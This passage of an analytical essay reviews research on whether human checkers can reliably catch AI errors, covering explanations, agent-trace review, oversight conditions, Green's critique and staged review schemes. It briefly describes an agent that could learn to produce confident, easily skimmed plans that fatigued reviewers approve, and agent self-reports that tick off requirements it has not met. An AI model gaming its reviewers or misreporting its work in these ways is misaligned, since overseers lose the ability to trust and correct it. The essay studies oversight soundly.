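All four sponsors sell software to businesses. Sage's report concludes that customers want AI whose reasoning they can review, and a supplier has an interest in customers believing this. The surveys all found that checking uses up a noticeable part of the time AI saves, but their figures depend too much on respondents' memory and the wording of the questions to show how large that part is.

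### AI debt

None of these surveys would capture the time that a mistake takes from someone outside the company who receives it. *AI Debt* (2026) uses its title to mean the obligation to repair that builds up when people produce AI-generated work faster than they validate it. The paper compares this to technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they take shortcuts. Like a loan, AI debt has a principal and an interest rate, but often someone other than the borrower has to repay it. For example, a judge may have to check a lawyer's citations.

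The paper offers a framework and does not measure the size of the debt. It mainly argues that organisations should evaluate AI across a whole workflow instead of counting the time its immediate user saves. Its proposals include registers of outstanding debt, checks that work must pass before it moves on, and rights for the people who receive the work.

In the benefits example, a reviewer who fully checks the 37 lowest-scored drafts misses about four errors. Repairing those letters takes other people more than six hours a day, over twice as long as the reviewer spends checking. Phone line staff and the appeals team do most of this work, so it would not appear in the review team's figures. The agency could link each corrected letter to the draft it came from and charge the repair time to the drafting system's budget.

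## Whether better conditions make checking reliable

The benefits agency could put the payslips beside each draft, give the reviewer more time, protect the right to reject a draft and measure how many errors the reviewer catches. The argument that such changes would make human checking reliable has four premises:

1. Given enough time, a worker can recognise the AI system's errors.
2. Given authority, the worker will act on them.
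3. Given good metrics, the worker's attention will last.
4. The whole arrangement costs less than the alternatives.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives a similar list of what a person needs to dependably reduce the risks of an AI system: *epistemic access* (knowing enough to see the problem and what to do about it), *causal power* (being able to change the outcome), *self-control* (being able to decide on an action and carry it out) and *fitting intentions* (wanting to do the job properly). For example, a checker lacks causal power if the agency sends a letter even after the checker rejects it.

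Under this definition, a reviewer is effective only if all four conditions hold, so fairly good conditions may not be enough. If each condition holds for 90% of the wrong drafts, independently of the others, all four hold for only 66% of them (0.9⁴), and the reviewer misses about a third of the errors.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. A reviewer who has 45 seconds for a four-minute check usually can't know enough to see the error, so under this definition they would not be responsible for missing it. The definition leaves out cost, so the fourth premise needs separate evidence.

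### Recognising the errors

Designers often try to make checking easier by having the AI system explain its answer. In most earlier experiments, explanations did not reduce overreliance, and in some they increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task.

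Participants in five studies had to decide which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted in the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest mazes it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace it step by step.

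In a small follow-up, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. But software that can detect the wall could also reject the route without a person. The result is more useful for errors that software can make visible but can't confirm. If the screen shows how the claimant's income was calculated next to the pay period on the payslip, the reviewer has a good chance of seeing that $600 × 2 is wrong for someone paid every two weeks. A paragraph explaining why the claimant qualifies would be more like the written route.

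Another method is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. A simulated AI overlooked that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

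| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Having to think first more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people who had no AI. It did not improve overall accuracy. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who had to think first were correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for the others.

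That five-point difference could be chance, but it would matter a lot where errors are rare. If the same differences applied to the benefits reviewer's 200 drafts, thinking first would catch about two more of the ten errors but spoil nine or ten more of the 190 correct drafts. A reviewer who can open the claim file should spoil fewer. But a 30-second wait before every draft would still take 100 of the 150 minutes available for checking.

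#### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the answer and stayed about the same (49%) after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

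The result was different for verbal logic. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 students answered questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six questions out of ten.

| What students saw | Right answers | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
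| Answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw the language model's explanation scored higher than the AI alone, which scored 60%. An explanation in words may be easier to follow for a verbal argument than for a visual pattern, but the two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

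Benefit letters are closer to the verbal questions, because a reviewer can follow the reasoning from a rule to a decision. But the students had everything they needed in the question. An explanation that the claimant earns $1,200 a month because two payslips add up to $1,200 is logical, and only the dates on the payslips show that it is wrong.

#### Reading an agent's record

Checking is harder when the AI system is an *agent*, which carries out a task in many steps by itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser to shop or look things up.

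In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

The second study tested three shorter ways of presenting the record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each format was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable,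 though a step in a sensible plan can still be carried out badly.

The third study combined the best features in a new screen and compared it with the original record.

| | Original record | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

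The new screen made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People may have found errors faster with it, but with so few participants, the interval for that effect includes no difference. It is more worrying that people who missed an error were more confident with the new screen, although the interval for this effect only just excludes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements marked as complete raised confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement could have a tick when the agent had not met it.

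A defender of the first premise could reply that these participants had never used the new screen and had about five minutes for each task. They could also search the web themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the designs. Both points are fair, but expertise does not remove the problem. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than about three quarters of them, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Access made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. One reason was that they treated the AI's assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading.

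The first premise is therefore true mainly of errors that a worker can easily catch by checking the output against separate evidence. Spending more time on the AI's own explanation of its work may only make people more confident that the work is right.

### Acting on the errors

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience grading student work checked marks that an AI system had given. They worked in psychology or computer science and met in groups of three. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each.

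Most workshop participants began by grading every answer again and comparing their mark with the AI's, but soon found that they could not finish this way. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Many felt frustrated, bored or useless. The workshops collected experiences and design ideas and did not measure detection rates, but they show how a person who knows a job well can slip back into doing it instead of overseeing it.

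They also show that authority does not determine which errors people choose to correct. One grader looked for answers the AI had given full marks and felt bad about taking marks away. Another looked for students the AI would wrongly fail and had a better experience. Similarly, a reviewer in the benefits office may be glad to restore a supplement that the system wrongly refused, but reluctant to remove one it wrongly granted. Sterz and colleagues would treat this as a question of intentions rather than causal power.

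The graders suggested some remedies when they designed their own screens. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, which might help with the reluctance Beck and colleagues found among people who had to enter the right value. Two groups left out the accept button for individual answers because it prompted them to grade each one.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people with the authority to override an algorithm also override it when it is right, and that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. In several parts of the US, judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

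Green mentions one exception. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an evaluation found that child welfare staff were able to override many of the errors in a tool that predicts risks to children. An override is more likely to help if the person has evidence that the tool lacked, and if the organisation can later find out who was right. Both conditions are difficult to meet when a judge predicts what a defendant will do, but easier when a payslip contradicts a letter. In the payslip case, the agency could also ask the reviewer to click on the document that supports the change. The second premise is more plausible for corrections of this kind than for general second thoughts.

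### Keeping attention from fading

Some evidence suggests that rewards make people check. In another study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 114 people solved large mazes and earned either one cent or 50 cents for each right answer. They accepted fewer wrong AI answers when they could earn 50 cents. But each session was short, and one AI answer in four was wrong. Paying for accuracy becomes much more expensive as errors become rarer.

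Workers may also want to check carefully but be unable to. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. Such a person may want to do well and still lack self-control as Sterz and colleagues define it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve an agent's requests all day tire and stop reading them. They also lose skills they no longer practice, as Bainbridge warned. If developers then treat approvals as successes and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. This would make the next round of checking worse.

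The last step is a prediction, and much of the evidence for the other steps concerns AI use in general, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Evidence closer to checking comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The comparison cannot exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if AI was responsible, it had weakened the doctors' independent judgement, which a checker needs.

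Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. Their reply is plausible for agents but weaker for the benefits system, which does one narrow job and may make the same kinds of mistake for years.

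To keep people alert, Mitchell and colleagues recommend:

- enforced breaks, and rotation between work with and without AI
- regular practice of the underlying task without help
- planted errors, with a break or retraining for people who miss them
- an end to targets for volume
- checkers who do not benefit when an output gets approved

They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as many outputs. They acknowledge that this tracking, like planting errors, is a form of surveillance.

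Most of these measures are changes to the job, not metrics. If a reviewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 40% over an afternoon, the agency can use that measurement to decide when to intervene, but only a rest or a different task might bring the rate back up. The third premise therefore overstates what metrics can do. The wider set of measures is sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues propose it without testing it.

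### Cheaper than what?

Suppose it takes 12 minutes to write a benefit decision by hand. Writing 200 decisions a day would take 2,400 minutes, three times the 800 minutes that full checks of AI drafts would take. But the agency pays for only 150 minutes of checking, because it compares full checking with superficial checking, which is even cheaper, rather than with manual work. The fourth premise, even if true, may not persuade an employer who doesn't bear the consequences of wrong letters.

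This is close to Green's main objection. He argues that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people can't reliably correct algorithms, so requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security. Such a requirement lets an agency adopt a flawed tool and then blame frontline staff when it causes harm. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, but called it merely a "second opinion" when critics pointed out its limits.

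Green's clearest example comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the vendors responsible for the use of such a system at all. He argues that if a tool needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Better checking could even do harm if it made an unjust tool look respectable.

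The objection is hard to answer when a tool is nearly always wrong, or when nobody should use it even if it were accurate. It is weaker for the benefits system, which is right 95% of the time and applies rules that someone can look up. Each error the reviewer catches there spares a claimant a wrong decision, even if the reviewer misses others. The evidence is also more mixed than Green's summary suggests, since people caught more errors in some of the later experiments.

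Green does not want to remove people from the process either. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why it should use an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would review this report before the agency could go ahead. Under this rule, the benefits agency would have to disclose that 150 minutes of checking leaves about eight wrong letters a day if the reviewer picks drafts at random. Its leaders, rather than the reviewer, would then decide whether to accept those errors.

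### Rationing attention

An organisation that cannot fully check every AI output can choose which ones people check, for example by letting the AI decide high-confidence cases alone. The arrangements below keep people involved to different degrees, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Arrangement | Who checks what | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | One radiologist reads most images, two read the riskiest | Measured in a randomised trial |
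| Norwegian newsrooms | A second AI model checks first, then people check everything | One measured rejection rate; times and errors are estimates |
| Utah acne prescriptions | A physician checks everything at first, then less | A plan, without results so far |

#### Two readers where the risk is highest

In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography screening, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. Reading work fell by 44%, so each examination had about 1.1 readings on average instead of the standard two.

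Detecting more cancers is of limited value if others are missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. Sánchez gives the results.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
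| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support. According to the summary on cancer.fr (2026), the researchers conclude that health services may consider introducing the method. They did not measure deaths from breast cancer or *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

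This trial is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because the new arrangement took less work than the old one and found more cancers. It is less direct evidence about checking, because the radiologists looked at the mammograms themselves and did not just approve a finished report. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the single reader added to the low-scored examinations.

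That reader still matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected in another group of women. Under the trial's rules, the rest, about one in eight, would have had only one reader. The benefits agency could apply the same principle by giving every draft a short look and the riskiest drafts a full check. But the short look would have to be enough to reveal errors, and the agency's reviewer has to open the payslips first, whereas a radiologist sees the whole mammogram at once.

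#### A person checks every story

Norway's largest newspaper, VG, publishes about 200 articles a day. An AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each, and a second model checks the suggestions. A journalist then reviews them, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that in October the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. This override rate doesn't show how many errors remained for the journalists.

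At the regional paper *Bergens Tidende*, AI writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter who wrote the story checks it. The paper's development editor estimates that this check takes from a few seconds to two minutes, and that an editor's check adds one or two minutes. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. Checking saves the reporter time, but if both checks take the longest estimated time, they total four minutes, about as long as writing by hand.

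The editor guesses that one in ten short versions needs a correction, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the main point is missing. The newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. Nobody measured any of these times or error rates. Trattner also discloses that the newspaper and VG's owner help fund his research centre, which makes him an insider.

Still, his explanation for the quick checks is convincing. The reporter already knows what the story says, whereas an office worker who receives someone else's AI draft must first find out what the right answer is. Employers could send drafts to the person who knows the case best. A caseworker who has just interviewed a claimant might notice a wrong income at once. The advantage lasts only as long as people do the original work, as they do at *Bergens Tidende*, which does not currently let AI write its stories.

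#### Review that loosens in stages

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

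Concentrating attention at the beginning makes sense, because the first patients are likely to reveal faults that testing missed. The short list also limits the harm a mistake can do. But after the first stage, which ends with the 100th patient, the physician can only correct a prescription and no longer stops it from reaching the patient.

Even if the physician found no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the physician catches every error. If the physician caught only a third of errors, as the primary care doctors did when editing drafted replies, the rate could be as high as 9%.

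The weekly sample has a similar limit. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, the physician would see an error about once every five weeks, even with perfect checking. Utah could learn more if, before relaxing the review, it had a second physician independently recheck some of the first 100 decisions to estimate how many errors the first physician misses.
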